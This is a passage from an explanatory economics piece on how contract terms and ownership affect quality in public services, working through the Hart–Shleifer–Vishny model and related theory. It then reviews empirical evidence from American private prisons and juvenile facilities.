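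Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that a worker who owns the equipment should receive stronger incentives for output. A courier paid by the parcel may ruin the company's van, but has reason to look after his own. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny reach a different result about ownership, based on who has the right to decide matters the contract doesn't cover.

### When the measure itself is misleading

Savings can also be a poor measure because two savings that look equal in the accounts may be worth different amounts to the buyer. Baker (1992) shows in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* that contracts generally fail to produce the best result when they pay for something other than the buyer's real objective, even if the seller doesn't mind risk.

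Suppose the caterer can save money by haggling or by using cheaper ingredients, and that saving x dollars by either method takes effort worth x²/2. At a given b, the caterer saves b dollars by each method. A dollar from haggling is worth a dollar to the buyer and caterer together. A dollar saved on ingredients is worth only s, after subtracting the harm to the dinner. Their total gain is

b(1 + s) − b²

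which is largest when b = (1 + s)/2.

If the cheaper ingredients do no harm, s is 1, the best contract is a fixed price, and the total gain is 1. If the harm cancels the saving, s is 0, the best b is 0.5, and the gain is 0.25. The buyer could double that gain by rewarding only the savings from haggling, but the accounts don't separate those from the savings on ingredients. If each dollar saved on ingredients does two dollars of harm, s is −1 and the buyer should not reward savings at all.

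The distortion depends on how far the extra savings from each action depart from its extra value to the buyer. A measure can be noisy without causing this distortion. If accounting errors were random, a caterer who didn't mind risk would ignore them and still put the right effort into each kind of saving. The ingredients example shows that effort can be distorted even when savings are measured exactly. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain that in Baker's own model, the agent misallocates effort across different circumstances, so the best incentives are weaker than standard theory suggests.

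In a survey of this research, Prendergast (1999) expects employers to avoid explicit performance pay in jobs where workers have many opportunities to shift effort towards what the employer rewards.

### Does cost-plus buy quality?

Strong incentives can damage quality, but weakening them doesn't necessarily produce it. In the example above, quality under cost-plus depended entirely on k, the seller's own motive. If k is zero and the tasks are substitutes, the seller provides no quality at any b, so a buyer who moves from a fixed price to cost-plus loses the savings without gaining any quality. If k is zero and the tasks are complements, quality falls from 0.67 under a fixed price to zero under cost-plus, because careful work was only a by-product of the effort to save.

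With k at 0.6 and the tasks as substitutes, moving from a fixed price to cost-plus raises quality from 0.13 to 0.60. Quality becomes easier to supply, so the seller can act on a motive it already had. A buyer should therefore ask what that motive is before giving up the savings from a fixed price.

Professional motives are one possibility. A surgeon may want patients to recover, and a shipwright may be ashamed of a bad weld, whatever the contract pays. Such motives can also lead to too much quality under cost-plus, since a seller who bears none of the expense has no financial reason to stop when further improvements aren't worth their cost. An engineer who loves engines may give the navy a better one than it needs. Too much quality can also result when the buyer pays for quality and shares the costs. Ovaere reports that British electricity networks bear about half of any extra cost but receive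 the full value of improvements in quality. They can therefore gain from an improvement that costs almost twice its value to consumers, and his model predicts too much quality.

Another possible motive is an informal promise that no court would enforce, such as a bonus for good work. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (1994) analyses such promises between a firm and its workers. The promise is credible only if the firm would lose more by breaking it than it would save, so the relationship must be valuable and the firm's alternative to it must be poor.

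A supplier can also have a motive to provide quality if its fee depends on sales. A hospital that receives its costs plus a margin for every patient earns more by treating more patients, and may raise quality to attract them. This incentive works only if patients can recognise quality and the hospital has room for them. Chalkley and Malcomson (1998) model a hospital that is limited by its capacity and provides quality out of altruism rather than to attract patients.

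### Telling patients about quality

Ma and Mak (2015), in *Information disclosure and the equivalence of prospective payment and cost reimbursement*, identify conditions under which the two payment systems lead a hospital to the same quality and cost-cutting effort. In their model, a hospital makes hidden efforts to improve care and to reduce its cost. The insurer pays either a fixed price per patient (prospective payment) or the cost of each treatment plus a margin. Patients can't judge quality, but the insurer can, and it decides what to publish about it.

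With a fixed price, the insurer should publish quality in full. The hospital bears the cost of treatment, so it makes the right effort to reduce that cost, and the right price also leads it to choose the right quality. That price is

p = B′(q)/D′(q)

or the extra benefit to society from a small improvement in quality, divided by the number of extra patients it attracts. If an improvement is worth $30,000 and brings in 10 more patients, the price should be $3,000 per patient.

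Under cost reimbursement, full publication would encourage the hospital to provide good care but not to provide it cheaply. Ma and Mak's insurer therefore publishes only a "value index", which combines quality q with savings on the cost C:

I = w·q + (1 − w)·(K − C)

where K is the highest possible cost and w is the weight on quality. Suppose K is 20, quality and cost are both 10, and w is one half. The index is then 10. If the hospital cuts its cost to 8, the index rises to 11, and patients who still believe the cost is 10 conclude that quality has risen to 12. The hospital attracts more patients by cutting costs, even though the insurer keeps the money saved. Patients aren't fooled in the end, because they come to expect these savings and interpret the index accordingly. With the right weight and margin, the hospital makes the same efforts as it would under the fixed price.

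The result holds only if patients trust the index and choose hospitals by it. The insurer must also observe quality and cost, and know enough about the hospital's efforts and patients' responses to set the weight correctly. It must be able to add or subtract a lump sum so that the hospital breaks even. Finally, the hospital must have no credible way to announce its own quality, since patients who knew the quality would ignore the index.

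An insurer that can measure quality well enough to publish it might also be able to pay for it directly, but Ma and Mak leave that possibility to other research. Their result therefore concerns quality that patients can't see but someone else can, and it doesn't apply to much of the quality that is missing from contracts.

Hospitals also provide several kinds of quality, such as pleasant rooms and careful surgery. Even if the insurer publishes figures on both, a single fixed price works only if each kind attracts patients in proportion to its benefit. Otherwise, the hospital invests too much in whatever attracts patients most easily, much as Baker's seller favours the actions that most improve the measure. Ma and Mak's insurer can correct this by publishing a weighted index of the two instead of separate figures.

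The equivalence fails if patients differ in cost and the hospital can turn them away. At a price of $3,000, a hospital loses $2,000 on a patient who needs $5,000 of treatment, so it refuses to admit them. Under cost reimbursement it has no reason to refuse, and the value index can still lead it to make the right efforts. Cost reimbursement does better here because the hospital admits the expensive patients, not because it takes better care of the others.

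## Who controls the facility: the Hart–Shleifer–Vishny model

A cost-sharing contract or a reward for extra sales affects quality by changing what the seller earns. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) instead examines who should make the decisions that a contract leaves open. A government that needs a prison can employ a manager to run it or hire a private firm to run it for five years. Either contract will leave some questions open, such as how experienced the guards should be. The facility's owner holds the residual control rights, which are the rights to decide these questions. In this model, a firm that runs a government building under a five-year contract counts as its owner for those five years, because it decides how to use the building.

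Ownership would not matter if contracts could cover everything. Hart (2003), in *Incomplete Contracts and Public Ownership*, explains that a government could then write whatever it wanted from a private firm into the contract. Hidden costs and hidden effort would limit what it could get, but the same limits would apply if it owned the firm. Laffont and Tirole's model of quality assumes such contracts, so a government can use it to decide how to pay a prison operator, but not whether to hire one or run the prison itself.

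### Two kinds of effort

The model has a government, a facility and one manager, who is either a public employee or the owner of the private firm. The two sides sign a contract for a basic service at a price P₀, which is a wage for the employee and a fee for the contractor. The basic service is worth B₀ to society and costs the manager C₀. After signing, the manager can look for ways to change it. She puts effort e into finding savings and effort i into finding improvements, with the results

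B = B₀ − b(e) + β(i)

C = C₀ − c(e)

where c(e) is the money saved, b(e) is the harm that the savings do to quality, and β(i) is the value of the improvements after subtracting what they cost to introduce. (The function b(e) has nothing to do with b, the power of a contract.) Hiring cheaper guards raises both c and b, while a new way of preventing fights raises β. The efforts are in dollars and the manager bears them herself.

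Neither kind of change breaches the contract, so the savings are a form of shading. The efforts, their results and the manager's costs are all observable but not verifiable, which rules out cost-plus and cost-sharing contracts. Unlike the tasks in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the two efforts don't compete for the manager's attention, so saving money reduces quality only through b(e).

Hart and colleagues assume that effort on savings and improvements has diminishing returns, and that each extra unit of effort on savings does at least as much harm as the last. They also assume that the harm from an extra saving never exceeds the amount saved. They acknowledge that this last assumption is substantive, since a contractor who leaves guards untrained could harm society by more than the training would have cost.

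### Bargaining over the manager's ideas

Once the manager has found savings and improvements, she and the government renegotiate. They split any gain from an agreement evenly, so each side's payoff depends on what it could get without an agreement.

A private manager doesn't need permission to introduce a saving, and she keeps all of it. An improvement is different, because the government doesn't have to pay for anything the contract doesn't mention. The two sides therefore bargain over β(i), and the manager gets half. Her payoff is

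P₀ − C₀ + c(e) + ½β(i) − e − i.

The harm b(e) falls on the public and doesn't appear in this expression.

A public manager needs the government's approval for both kinds of change. The government could also replace her and use her ideas without her, but some of the knowledge would leave with her, and the government would lose a share λ of the ideas' net value. If λ is 1, the ideas are worth nothing without her; if λ is 0, anyone could carry them out. (This λ is unrelated to the one in Laffont and Tirole's model.) The two sides bargain over the share λ, and the manager gets half of it:

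P₀ − C₀ + (λ/2)[c(e) − b(e) + β(i)] − e − i.

Because the government has to approve the savings, the harm they do now reduces the manager's reward.

In each case, the manager increases each effort until the last dollar spent on it returns exactly a dollar to her, whereas the best level for society is where the last dollar returns a dollar to society as a whole.

| | Effort to save money | Effort to improve quality |
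|---|---|---|
| Best for society | c′ − b′ = 1 | β′ = 1 |
| Private manager | c′ = 1 | β′/2 = 1 |
| Public manager | (λ/2)(c′ − b′) = 1 | (λ/2)β′ = 1 |

The model's first two propositions follow from the table. Under Proposition 1, a private manager puts too much effort into saving money and too little into improving quality. Under Proposition 2, a public manager puts too little effort into both. She also puts less effort into quality than a private manager would, unless she is irreplaceable (λ = 1), in which case they put in the same amount.

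The government doesn't pay the private manager to give up a harmful saving because, by the time they negotiate, she has already made the effort to find it. The saving is worth at least as much as the harm, so the two sides together would gain nothing by stopping her. The waste occurs earlier, when she spends effort finding a saving that does almost as much harm as good.

If the harm could exceed the saving, the government *would* pay a private manager to give the saving up, and the same bargaining rule would give her a reason to look for more harmful savings. Suppose she finds a way to save 8 that would do 12 of harm. Abandoning it makes the two sides 4 better off, so she receives the 8 she could have saved plus half of the 4, or 10. If the harm were 16, she would receive 12.

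### A worked example

Suppose the manager's efforts produce savings of c(e) = 4√e and improvements of β(i) = 4√i, and each dollar saved does θ dollars of harm, so b = θc. Each extra unit of cost-cutting effort e then adds less harm than the last, contrary to the paper's assumption. The conditions in the table still hold because the saving minus the harm, (1 − θ)·4√e, has diminishing returns.

A private manager works on savings until 2/√e = 1, so e = 4 and she saves 8 regardless of θ. She works on improvements until 1/√i = 1, so i = 1 and the improvements are worth 4. A public manager chooses i = λ² and e = λ²(1 − θ)², so she works less on savings when they do more harm.

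The next table shows results for mild harm (θ = 0.25) and severe harm (θ = 0.75). The last column gives total surplus, which is the saving plus the change in quality, minus the manager's effort. It leaves out B₀ − C₀, which is the same in every row.

| Harm per dollar saved | Who is in charge | Saving | Change in quality | Manager's effort | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Best possible | 6 | +6.5 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
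| 0.25 | Private manager | 8 | +2 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.25 | Public manager, λ = 1 | 3 | +3.25 | 1.56 | 4.69 |
| 0.25 | Public manager, λ = 0.5 | 1.5 | +1.63 | 0.39 | 2.73 |
| 0.75 | Best possible | 2 | +6.5 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| 0.75 | Private manager | 8 | −2 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | Public manager, λ = 1 | 1 | +3.25 | 1.06 | 3.19 |
| 0.75 | Public manager, λ = 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.63 | 0.27 | 1.86 |

The total surplus is 7 − 8θ under a private manager and (4λ − λ²)[1 + (1 − θ)²] under a public one. When λ is 1, private management is better only if θ is below 1/3. When λ is 0.5, the limit rises to about 0.63 because the public manager has little reason to look for either kind of idea.

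When the harm is severe, the private manager's savings are worth 8, but they cause 6 of harm and take 4 of effort to find, so society is 2 worse off than if she had not looked for them. Her improvements are worth 3 after effort, which brings the total to 1.

With mild harm and λ at 1, private management produces the larger surplus even though quality is lower (+2, against +3.25 under public management), so a government that looked only at quality would choose the wrong manager. If λ is 0.5, the private manager delivers both a larger saving and better quality.

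### When each owner does better

Proposition 3 describes two cases in which private ownership is better. In the first, savings do very little harm, so the private manager's strong incentives are useful both for cutting costs and for improving quality. In the second, there are few savings to find, so the private manager can't do much damage by looking for them. Only the effort to improve quality matters in that case, and a private manager puts more effort into it as long as the public manager is at all replaceable.

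Under Proposition 4, public ownership is better when the cost savings do nearly as much harm as they are worth and either the public manager is almost irreplaceable or there is little scope for improving quality. If neither of the last two holds, the private manager's improvements can outweigh the harm. In the example with θ = 0.75, private management is better if λ is below about 0.25, because a public manager who is so easy to replace does hardly anything.

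According to Proposition 5, costs are always lower under private ownership, but quality may be higher or lower. The private manager does more to damage quality and generally more to improve it, and the model doesn't determine which effect is larger.

Hart and colleagues contrast this result with Laffont and Tirole's. Without the effort i, the government in their model would choose between a cheaper private service and a better public one. They compare that choice to chapter 4 of Laffont and Tirole's book, in which stronger incentives reduce both costs and quality. With i, a private manager can deliver both lower costs and higher quality, which they think happens in "arguably most" cases. The contrast fits Laffont and Tirole's experience goods better than their search goods, because the government can reward sales of search goods.

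In their model, the private manager owns the firm. In a large company, shareholders and managers can share the gains from shading, so the company still has too strong a reason to save money. The effect on improvements is less clear. A company manager may be harder to replace than a public one if shareholders are scattered, but she has to share the value of her ideas with them as well as with the government.

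### Ownership and the payment rule

Both managers in the model receive a fixed sum P₀ and pay the costs themselves. They behave differently because only one of them needs permission to make changes. Since the model doesn't compare payment rules, it doesn't prove that fixed-price contracts produce worse quality than cost-plus contracts, as readers sometimes think. Proposition 5 also leaves open whether private firms provide worse quality. In the 1996 working-paper version, Hart and colleagues went further, writing that government ownership is as a general rule a mistake for both cost and quality.

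Public ownership is a little like a cost-sharing contract in that a public manager keeps at most half the value of a saving. But she also bears the same share of any harm the saving causes, while a contractor who pays half its costs keeps half of every saving regardless of the harm.

The case for public ownership in this example depends entirely on the assumption that the government can't verify a private manager's costs and so can't share them, yet governments do reimburse some contractors for their costs. Suppose a court could verify the private manager's costs, so that the government could choose a contract power below 1. At a power of 1 − θ, she would keep exactly the part of each saving that is a real gain to society, so she would put the right effort into savings. Total surplus would be 3.25 with severe harm and 5.25 with mild harm, compared with 3.19 and 4.69 under an irreplaceable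 public manager. Private management with the right cost share is better for every θ below 1.

Dalen and Moen, in *The Proper Scope of Governments When Costs Are Contractible*, add cost-sharing to the model but also let a private manager run up costs for her own benefit, for example by buying a better company car or charging the government for expenses from another business. If the government reimburses most of her costs, she has less reason to shade quality but more reason to spend money on herself. A government that owns the facility can watch its spending more closely. Dalen and Moen conclude that public ownership is still better if private managers would otherwise seriously damage quality. Their argument requires that the government can verify costs well enough to reimburse them, but not well enough to refuse to pay for the manager's private benefits.

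Schmitz, in *The Proper Scope of Government Reconsidered*, makes two criticisms of the research that followed the 1997 paper. Ownership stops mattering in these models if the parties can write incentive contracts. The models also can't explain why negotiations break down, because the two sides always agree to carry out every worthwhile idea. In the 1997 model, the manager may misdirect effort before negotiations, but neither side then blocks a good improvement by asking too much for it. Schmitz attributes both weaknesses to the assumption that the two sides have the same information. When he assumes private information instead, he finds that different owners lead to different kinds of failure after the investments have been made.

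### Other answers to the ownership question

The government and the manager can also own the facility together, an arrangement called *partial privatisation*. Joint ownership usually does worse than the alternatives in incomplete-contract models, but *Partial Privatization and Incomplete Contracts* shows that it can be the best arrangement in this setting. It gives the manager some of the incentive to improve quality that a public employee lacks, while restraining a private owner's excessive cost-cutting.

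Besley and Ghatak, in *Government Versus Private Ownership of Public Goods*, reach a simpler rule: if contracts are incomplete, a public good should belong to the party that values its benefits more, even if the other party makes the main investment. Under this rule, for example, a charity should own a homeless shelter if it cares about the shelter more than the city does, even if the city invests more in it. The rule doesn't fit the 1997 model, in which only the government values quality but a profit-seeking manager should sometimes be the owner. The rule also assumes that negotiations go smoothly. *Government versus private ownership of public goods*, a later discussion paper on bargaining frictions, finds that if negotiations can run into difficulty, the best owner depends on technology as well as on who values the good more.

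Hart adapted the model to the choice between separate firms to build and run a prison and a single firm to do both. Governments call the second arrangement a public-private partnership. All the firms are private, so the choice affects only which costs the builder has to consider. The builder can make a productive investment, such as an airier building that is more pleasant and cheaper to run. It can also make a wasteful one; Hart's example is an electric fence that lets the operator employ fewer guards but isn't what the government had in mind.

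A firm hired only to build puts up the cheapest building the contract allows and makes neither investment, because the later savings go to someone else. A firm that also runs the prison makes both. Separate contracts are therefore better if the government can specify the building well but not the service, and a combined contract is better if the reverse is true. Hart suggests, with some hesitation, that prisons and schools belong in the first group and hospitals in the second. He adds that a combined contract may lose its benefits if it leaves out details of the building, since the builder can then economise more freely on the productive investment too.

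### Competition

Hart and colleagues distinguish privatisation from competition, since public organisations can compete with one another and a private firm can have a monopoly. They leave competition out of their main model but work through a simple case of it. Suppose customers buy directly from private suppliers, can judge quality, and have many suppliers to choose from at every level of quality. A supplier that lowers quality then has to accept a lower price, and one that improves it can charge the full value of the improvement. The supplier therefore earns c(e) − b(e) + β(i), and its own interest leads it to choose the best possible levels of e and i. In the worked example, the surplus would be 6.25 with mild harm and 4.25 with severe harm. A public manager would do worse, because she would still have to bargain with the government over every idea.

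Much of this still holds if the government pays on the customers' behalf, as it does with school vouchers. Suppliers still lose business when they lower quality, provided customers can recognise it and switch to another supplier. The argument is weaker if the government chooses the supplier itself. The government can threaten to replace a bad contractor with another firm, but it can also replace a bad public manager, so this sort of competition doesn't clearly favour private ownership.

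### Corruption and patronage

In the main model, the government seeks the best outcome for the public, excluding the manager. Hart and colleagues also consider a case in which a politician who takes bribes decides whether to privatise a prison, and an honest official then negotiates the contract.

A firm that obtains the prison can expect half the total surplus when it negotiates with the official. If many firms want the prison, the politician can demand that entire half as a bribe. A would-be public manager would pay nothing, because the official could appoint someone else before any contract is signed, so she can't expect a share of the surplus. In the example with severe harm and an irreplaceable public manager, suppose the basic service creates a surplus of 10. The total surplus is then 11 under private ownership and 13.19 under public ownership. The politician can collect a bribe of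 5.5 by privatising and nothing otherwise, so he privatises and society loses 2.19.

Lazy politicians can also do more harm by privatising. They may choose a poor contractor, pay too much or fail to enforce the terms, and the contract locks the government into the result.

Patronage has the opposite effect. A politician may keep a service public in order to give supporters jobs or pay them above the market wage. The extra staff may provide better service than the public would want to pay for. Hart and colleagues suggest this may have been true of state airlines such as Air France and Lufthansa. If so, the lower quality of a private airline would not show that it was less efficient. Before privatising a service, a reformer therefore needs to judge whether corruption or patronage is the greater problem in the country.

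### From refuse collection to foreign policy

Hart and colleagues built the model with prisons in mind but also apply it to other services. They favour private refuse collection because cheaper workers and poorly maintained lorries probably do little harm to quality. They favour private weapons production because innovation is very valuable and the government can limit harm to quality by specifying how the weapons must perform. The propositions don't settle the question for schools, but Hart and colleagues conjecture that competition through vouchers makes the case for private schools very strong.

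Critics of vouchers object that private schools would turn away children who are expensive to teach. The model doesn't include this kind of selection. Hart and colleagues leave open whether contracts could prevent it and how much harm it would do.

Foreign policy presents another problem, because the government keeps changing what it wants. If a private firm had a contract to conduct American policy towards Russia, the government would have had to renegotiate when Russia abandoned communism, and the firm could have demanded a lot of money for agreeing. In principle, the government could recover the money in advance by auctioning the contract, but there might be no bidder rich enough to pay what it was worth. A public employee is easy to replace, which is an advantage here. Williamson (1999) also uses foreign affairs to examine which tasks suit a public bureaucracy, but he starts from the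 costs of different kinds of transaction.

The argument about the armed forces depends on when the government can act. A general who works for the state could try to use his weapons against it, but the government can dismiss him as soon as it becomes suspicious. If a private company owned the weapons, the government would have to wait for a clear breach of contract, and by then it might be too late.

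Health care fits the model least well. Cutting costs can do great harm, which favours public control, but innovation can do great good, which favours private control. Competition helps less than in education, because patients often can't tell whether a hospital has withheld care to save money. American insurers and public programmes also used to pay private hospitals on a cost-plus basis, which the model can't represent. By 1997, these payers had begun to switch to fixed fees, which are much closer to the model's form of payment, and Hart and colleagues were not surprised that worries about the quality of care had grown.

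## What happened in private prisons

American governments usually pay a private prison operator a fixed price per prisoner per day. *Can Imprisonment be Cheaper?* (Kantorowicz, 2014) reports that these governments also tend to guarantee a minimum number of prisoners. *Impacts of Private Prison Contracting on Inmate Time Served and Recidivism* (Mukherjee, 2021) reports that in Mississippi the price depends on the security level of the bed and the state contributes to inmates' health expenses, but little else affects the payment.

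The daily payment is a fixed price for each day of custody, with a contract power of 1. Suppose the state pays $50 a day and the operator spends $45, including $3 on a welding class. If the operator cancels the class, its daily profit rises from $5 to $8. If a prisoner who would have become a welder commits another burglary instead, the operator loses nothing and may earn money by holding him again.

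The daily price also rewards volume, as paying a ferry company by ticket sales would. But passengers can avoid a dirty ferry, while prisoners go where the state sends them, so the number of occupied beds doesn't indicate a prison's quality. Contracts in England and Wales come closer to paying for performance. Kantorowicz reports that they set measurable targets and let the government deduct money when an operator misses them, though the fee otherwise works much like a daily price.

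### What the early contracts left open

In the mid-1990s, private companies held about 3 percent of American prisoners. Hart and colleagues estimated that private prisons were perhaps 10 percent cheaper per prisoner. Labour made up two-thirds of the cost of running a prison, and public guards earned roughly 15 percent more than private ones, so the difference in pay could account for the whole saving. Part of that difference was a union premium, which private prisons could avoid paying without directly harming prisoners, but part reflected less qualified staff, which may harm them. The cost figures were also disputed. Private prisons seemed to receive less violent inmates, and the comparisons often left out what the government spent on overseeing them, both of which would exaggerate the saving. But the comparisons also often left out the capital costs of public prisons, which would understate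 it.

The American Correctional Association, which accredits prisons, had 463 standards for adult institutions. To be accredited, a prison had to meet all 38 mandatory standards and 90 percent of the other 425. Most of the standards regulated process. They required a prison to have a written policy on a subject and staff to carry it out, but the prison could usually decide what the policy said. Written policies still have some value, since inmates can complain or sue when staff break them. The food standards were more specific and covered the number of meals, the time between them and their calories.

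A 1990 contract between the Corrections Corporation of America (CCA) and the government of Nashville and Davidson County, Tennessee, relied heavily on these standards. CCA agreed to build a prison and run it for three years for a fixed construction fee and a daily price per prisoner. It had to obtain accreditation within two years and allow three government employees, including a contract monitor, to be there permanently. Hart and colleagues concluded that such a contract could deal with many aspects of quality.

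The use of force and the quality of the guards were harder to specify. The mandatory standard allowed force only as a last resort, for purposes such as self-defence and preventing escapes, and required a written report afterwards. The Tennessee contract let guards use non-deadly force to enforce the prison's regulations and orders, which restricted them very little. Guards needed 120 hours of training in their first year, but the standards set few requirements for its quality. The contract required only a quarter of the security staff to have a year's experience, and only during the first year. An operator could therefore save money on guards without breaking any rule.

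Tennessee's state government later compared a CCA prison with two public ones and rated all three very highly. But over fifteen months the private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, against 21 and 51 at the public prisons, and 30 uses of force, against 4 and 6. The state gave these figures little weight because the prisons may have reported incidents differently. If the private prison recorded minor injuries that the public ones left out, it would look more violent by comparison than it was, and a comparison of three prisons can't rule that out.

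### ESMOR

The company ESMOR ran a detention centre in Elizabeth, New Jersey, for the Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS). It won the contract by bidding far less than a competitor, partly because it planned to pay lower wages. The detainees were foreigners caught trying to enter the country through Kennedy and Newark airports and awaiting deportation. When they rioted on June 18, 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone.

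ESMOR shaded its contract by employing guards who had previously guarded goods in warehouses, which the contract's wording allowed even though it specified the types of worker to hire. The INS found that ESMOR had also breached the contract by providing less training than it required. An INS official had complained about the centre several months before the riot, and ESMOR had encouraged the agency to reassign that official. The company also told its guards not to share information with INS staff on the premises. Hart and colleagues' model explains the hiring of warehouse guards, but not the training shortfall, which the INS could have proved and acted on.

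ESMOR's share price fell from $20 to $7 after news of the riot (Volokh, 2002). Fear of a similar loss may deter other operators from causing harm, but mainly harm dramatic enough to make the news.

Hart and colleagues' model favours public ownership when cost savings do almost as much harm as they are worth and there is little scope for improvement. They thought prisons came close to meeting these conditions, but described this as an impression and acknowledged that nobody had systematic evidence on quality. They argued most firmly against privatising maximum-security prisons, where guards rely on the threat of force. Only 4 of the 88 private adult prisons in a 1995 census were maximum-security.

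They also considered whether competition could help. If judges could choose where to send each convict, good prisons would attract more business, although some judges might prefer a harsh prison. Letting convicts choose would be worse, since an operator could attract them by tolerating drugs and gangs.

Volokh took a more favourable view of the early studies. None of the more rigorous ones found that private prisons had lower quality on average, and most found they did better on most measures. Hart and colleagues themselves cite a survey of three women's prisons in New Mexico that favoured the private one. But few of the studies were rigorous, and Volokh warns that none of them seriously controlled for the staff-to-inmate ratio or for the inmates' age and race. Volokh also lists savings that needn't harm prisoners, such as building prisons in half the time and employing about a third as many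 administrators.

### Young offenders in Florida

Florida had enough facilities and good enough records for a better comparison. In *The Effectiveness of Juvenile Correctional Facilities*, Bayer and Pozen (2005) studied young offenders who left juvenile facilities in Florida between July 1997 and June 1999. Their main sample contains 5,322 youths aged 17 or under from moderate-risk and high-risk facilities. Nonprofit organisations had held half of them, for-profit companies 19 percent, the state 19 percent and county sheriffs 12 percent.

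Within a year of release, 51 percent of the youths had a new adjudication, the juvenile equivalent of a conviction. The state had spent an average of $24,089 per stay. The table shows how the other facilities compared with for-profit ones, after controlling for differences between the youths.

| Who ran the facility | Youths with a new adjudication within a year | Cost to the state per release |
|---|---|---|
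| State | 5.3 percentage points fewer | $11,563 more |
| Nonprofit organisation | 6.0 percentage points fewer | $6,123 more |
| County sheriff | 7.1 percentage points fewer | $2,760 more (not statistically significant) |

Bayer and Pozen controlled for criminal history, age, neighbourhood, sentencing court and the security level the judge chose. For-profit facilities received more difficult youths, but these controls reduced the differences in reoffending by only 15 to 25 percent. The officials who placed the youths may have known things that weren't in the records, so the remaining differences could partly reflect which youths went to which facilities. One advantage of adjudications over the injury counts from Tennessee is that they come from courts rather than from the facilities.

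Control rights do not easily explain the difference between for-profit and nonprofit facilities, since both kinds of private operator decide what the contract leaves open. The operators differ in how much they care about profit, and perhaps in how much they care about the youths. In the earlier example of a seller dividing its effort between savings and quality, this would be a difference in k, the seller's own motive for quality.

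Bayer and Pozen calculate that for-profit facilities save nothing over nonprofit ones in the long run, because the state later spends more on confining the youths who reoffend. This result doesn't count any harm to victims, but it depends on looking beyond the first year. Six more returns to custody for every hundred releases would cost only about $1,450 per release, far less than the $6,123 saved. But a youth who returns once may return again. If the chance of returning is 55 percent after each release from a for-profit facility and 49 percent after each release from a nonprofit one, a youth can expect 1.22 further stays in the first case and 0.96 in the second. The difference costs about $6,300.

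Florida published reports on how many youths from each facility reoffended, and it could stop using the worst facilities. Bayer and Pozen expect for-profit operators to do worse where nobody monitors reoffending.

### Longer stays in Mississippi

Mukherjee's study of adult prisoners deals with selection more directly. Mississippi law required private prisons to cost at least 10 percent less than public ones. Private prison guards earned about $35,000 a year, compared with $50,000 in public prisons. Because private beds were cheaper, the state filled them first. Each new private prison was full within two weeks of opening, so an inmate's chance of going to one depended partly on whether the state opened or expanded a private prison during his sentence. Mukherjee used this variation to separate the effect of the prison from differences between inmates.

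The sample covers 26,593 prison sentences of one to six years that men began between May 1996 and July 2004. About 19 percent included time in a private prison. Mukherjee estimates that this added 90 days to a man's stay, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 38 to 141 days. An ordinary regression with the same controls gives 85 days. The 90-day estimate applies to inmates who went to a private prison only because new beds had become available.

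Mukherjee's model explains how a daily price could cause this. If the state pays P a day and custody costs the operator C, each extra day earns P − C. Delaying release by d days also costs the operator Md², where M is a number that reflects how difficult this is. The most profitable delay is

d = (P − C)/(2M).

With a daily profit of $9 and an M of 0.05, the operator would keep each inmate for an extra 90 days.

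A parole board of five state employees decides when most inmates leave, but it considers their conduct in prison, including any misconduct the operator's staff report. Among men admitted from 2000 on, 46 percent of those in private prisons had at least one recorded infraction, compared with 18 percent in public prisons. After controlling for the inmates' backgrounds, Mukherjee still finds a gap of 9 to 14 percentage points. This result is less secure than the one on time served because Mukherjee couldn't use the same method, as the infraction records began after most of the private prisons had opened.

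Private guards may have reported more infractions to keep beds occupied, which would be closer to falsifying a measure than to shading. Poor conditions may instead have led to more misconduct, or private prisons may have reported misconduct that public ones ignored. The financial motive is also weaker than it appears from the formula, since the private prisons were nearly full and the state would soon have sent someone else to fill an empty bed.

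Whatever the cause, longer stays offset some of the saving from a lower daily price. Mukherjee concludes that they cancel half of it, which is consistent with the paper's second estimate that private inmates serve an extra 4.8 percent of their sentences. The 90-day estimate implies a greater loss. Private inmates served about 967 days on average, so an extra 90 days would be 9.3 percent of that time and would cancel nearly all of a 10 percent saving.

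The results are too imprecise to show whether private prisons increased reoffending. Mukherjee estimates that private prisons raised the share of men who committed a new felony within three years by 1.7 percentage points, from a base of about 25 percent. The confidence interval runs from a reduction of 5.7 points to an increase of 9.1. Earlier studies of adults, which did less to account for selection, found no difference in Florida and a 16 percent higher rate in Oklahoma.

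### Federal contract prisons

The US Justice Department Inspector General's *Review of the Federal Bureau of Prisons' Monitoring of Contract Prisons* (2016) compared 14 private prisons that held federal inmates with 14 that the Bureau ran itself, using eight types of safety and security data from fiscal years 2011 to 2014. The private prisons did worse on six of them, including contraband, lockdowns and inmate discipline, and better on the other two, drug tests and sexual misconduct. They also had higher rates of assault, and their staff confiscated eight times as many mobile phones.

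The inspectors chose public prisons with comparable populations but couldn't account for all the effects of inmates' backgrounds and prison locations. The private prisons mainly held low-security men who were not US citizens. GEO Group, one of the three companies that ran them, objected that the inspectors had compared unlike prisons and argued that the data showed private prisons were at least as safe as public ones. GEO had an interest in that conclusion, but its objection to the comparison had some merit.

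Some of the measures are also ambiguous. Guards may find more phones because inmates smuggle in more or because the guards search more thoroughly. The Bureau criticised the three private prisons that the inspectors visited for deficiencies that included a failure to start disciplinary proceedings in more than half of the incidents its monitors reviewed over six months. The disciplinary record of such a prison would understate misconduct, whereas stricter reporting in Mississippi's private prisons could have exaggerated it.

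The inspectors also found that the Bureau had left some requirements out of its contracts. From January 2007 to March 2009, its contract for two compounds at the Reeves County Detention Center in Texas had no minimum staffing level, because the Bureau wanted to reduce costs. After inmates rioted there in early 2009, the Bureau concluded that low staffing had not directly caused the disturbance but had directly affected security and health services. It then added a minimum number of guards to the contract. A court can verify how many guards work in a prison, so staffing was a contractible part of quality.

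Two of the three prisons the inspectors visited put new inmates in units normally used for punishment or isolation until ordinary beds became free. The Bureau stopped this and changed all its contracts to forbid it. DOJ OIG also criticised the checklist that the Bureau's on-site monitors used, because it didn't include checking how many guards were actually on duty or whether new inmates had received a medical examination. If nobody checks, a buyer can fail to get even the quality that it could have verified.

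In August 2016, Deputy Attorney General Sally Yates told the Bureau to let its private prison contracts expire or substantially reduce them. A later memorandum, quoted in Reason Foundation's *Examining the Inspector General’s Report on Private Prisons*, reversed this policy. Immigration detention relied much more on private companies, which ran 73 percent of the centres according to 2016 figures that Mukherjee cites.

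### Private guards under a public warden

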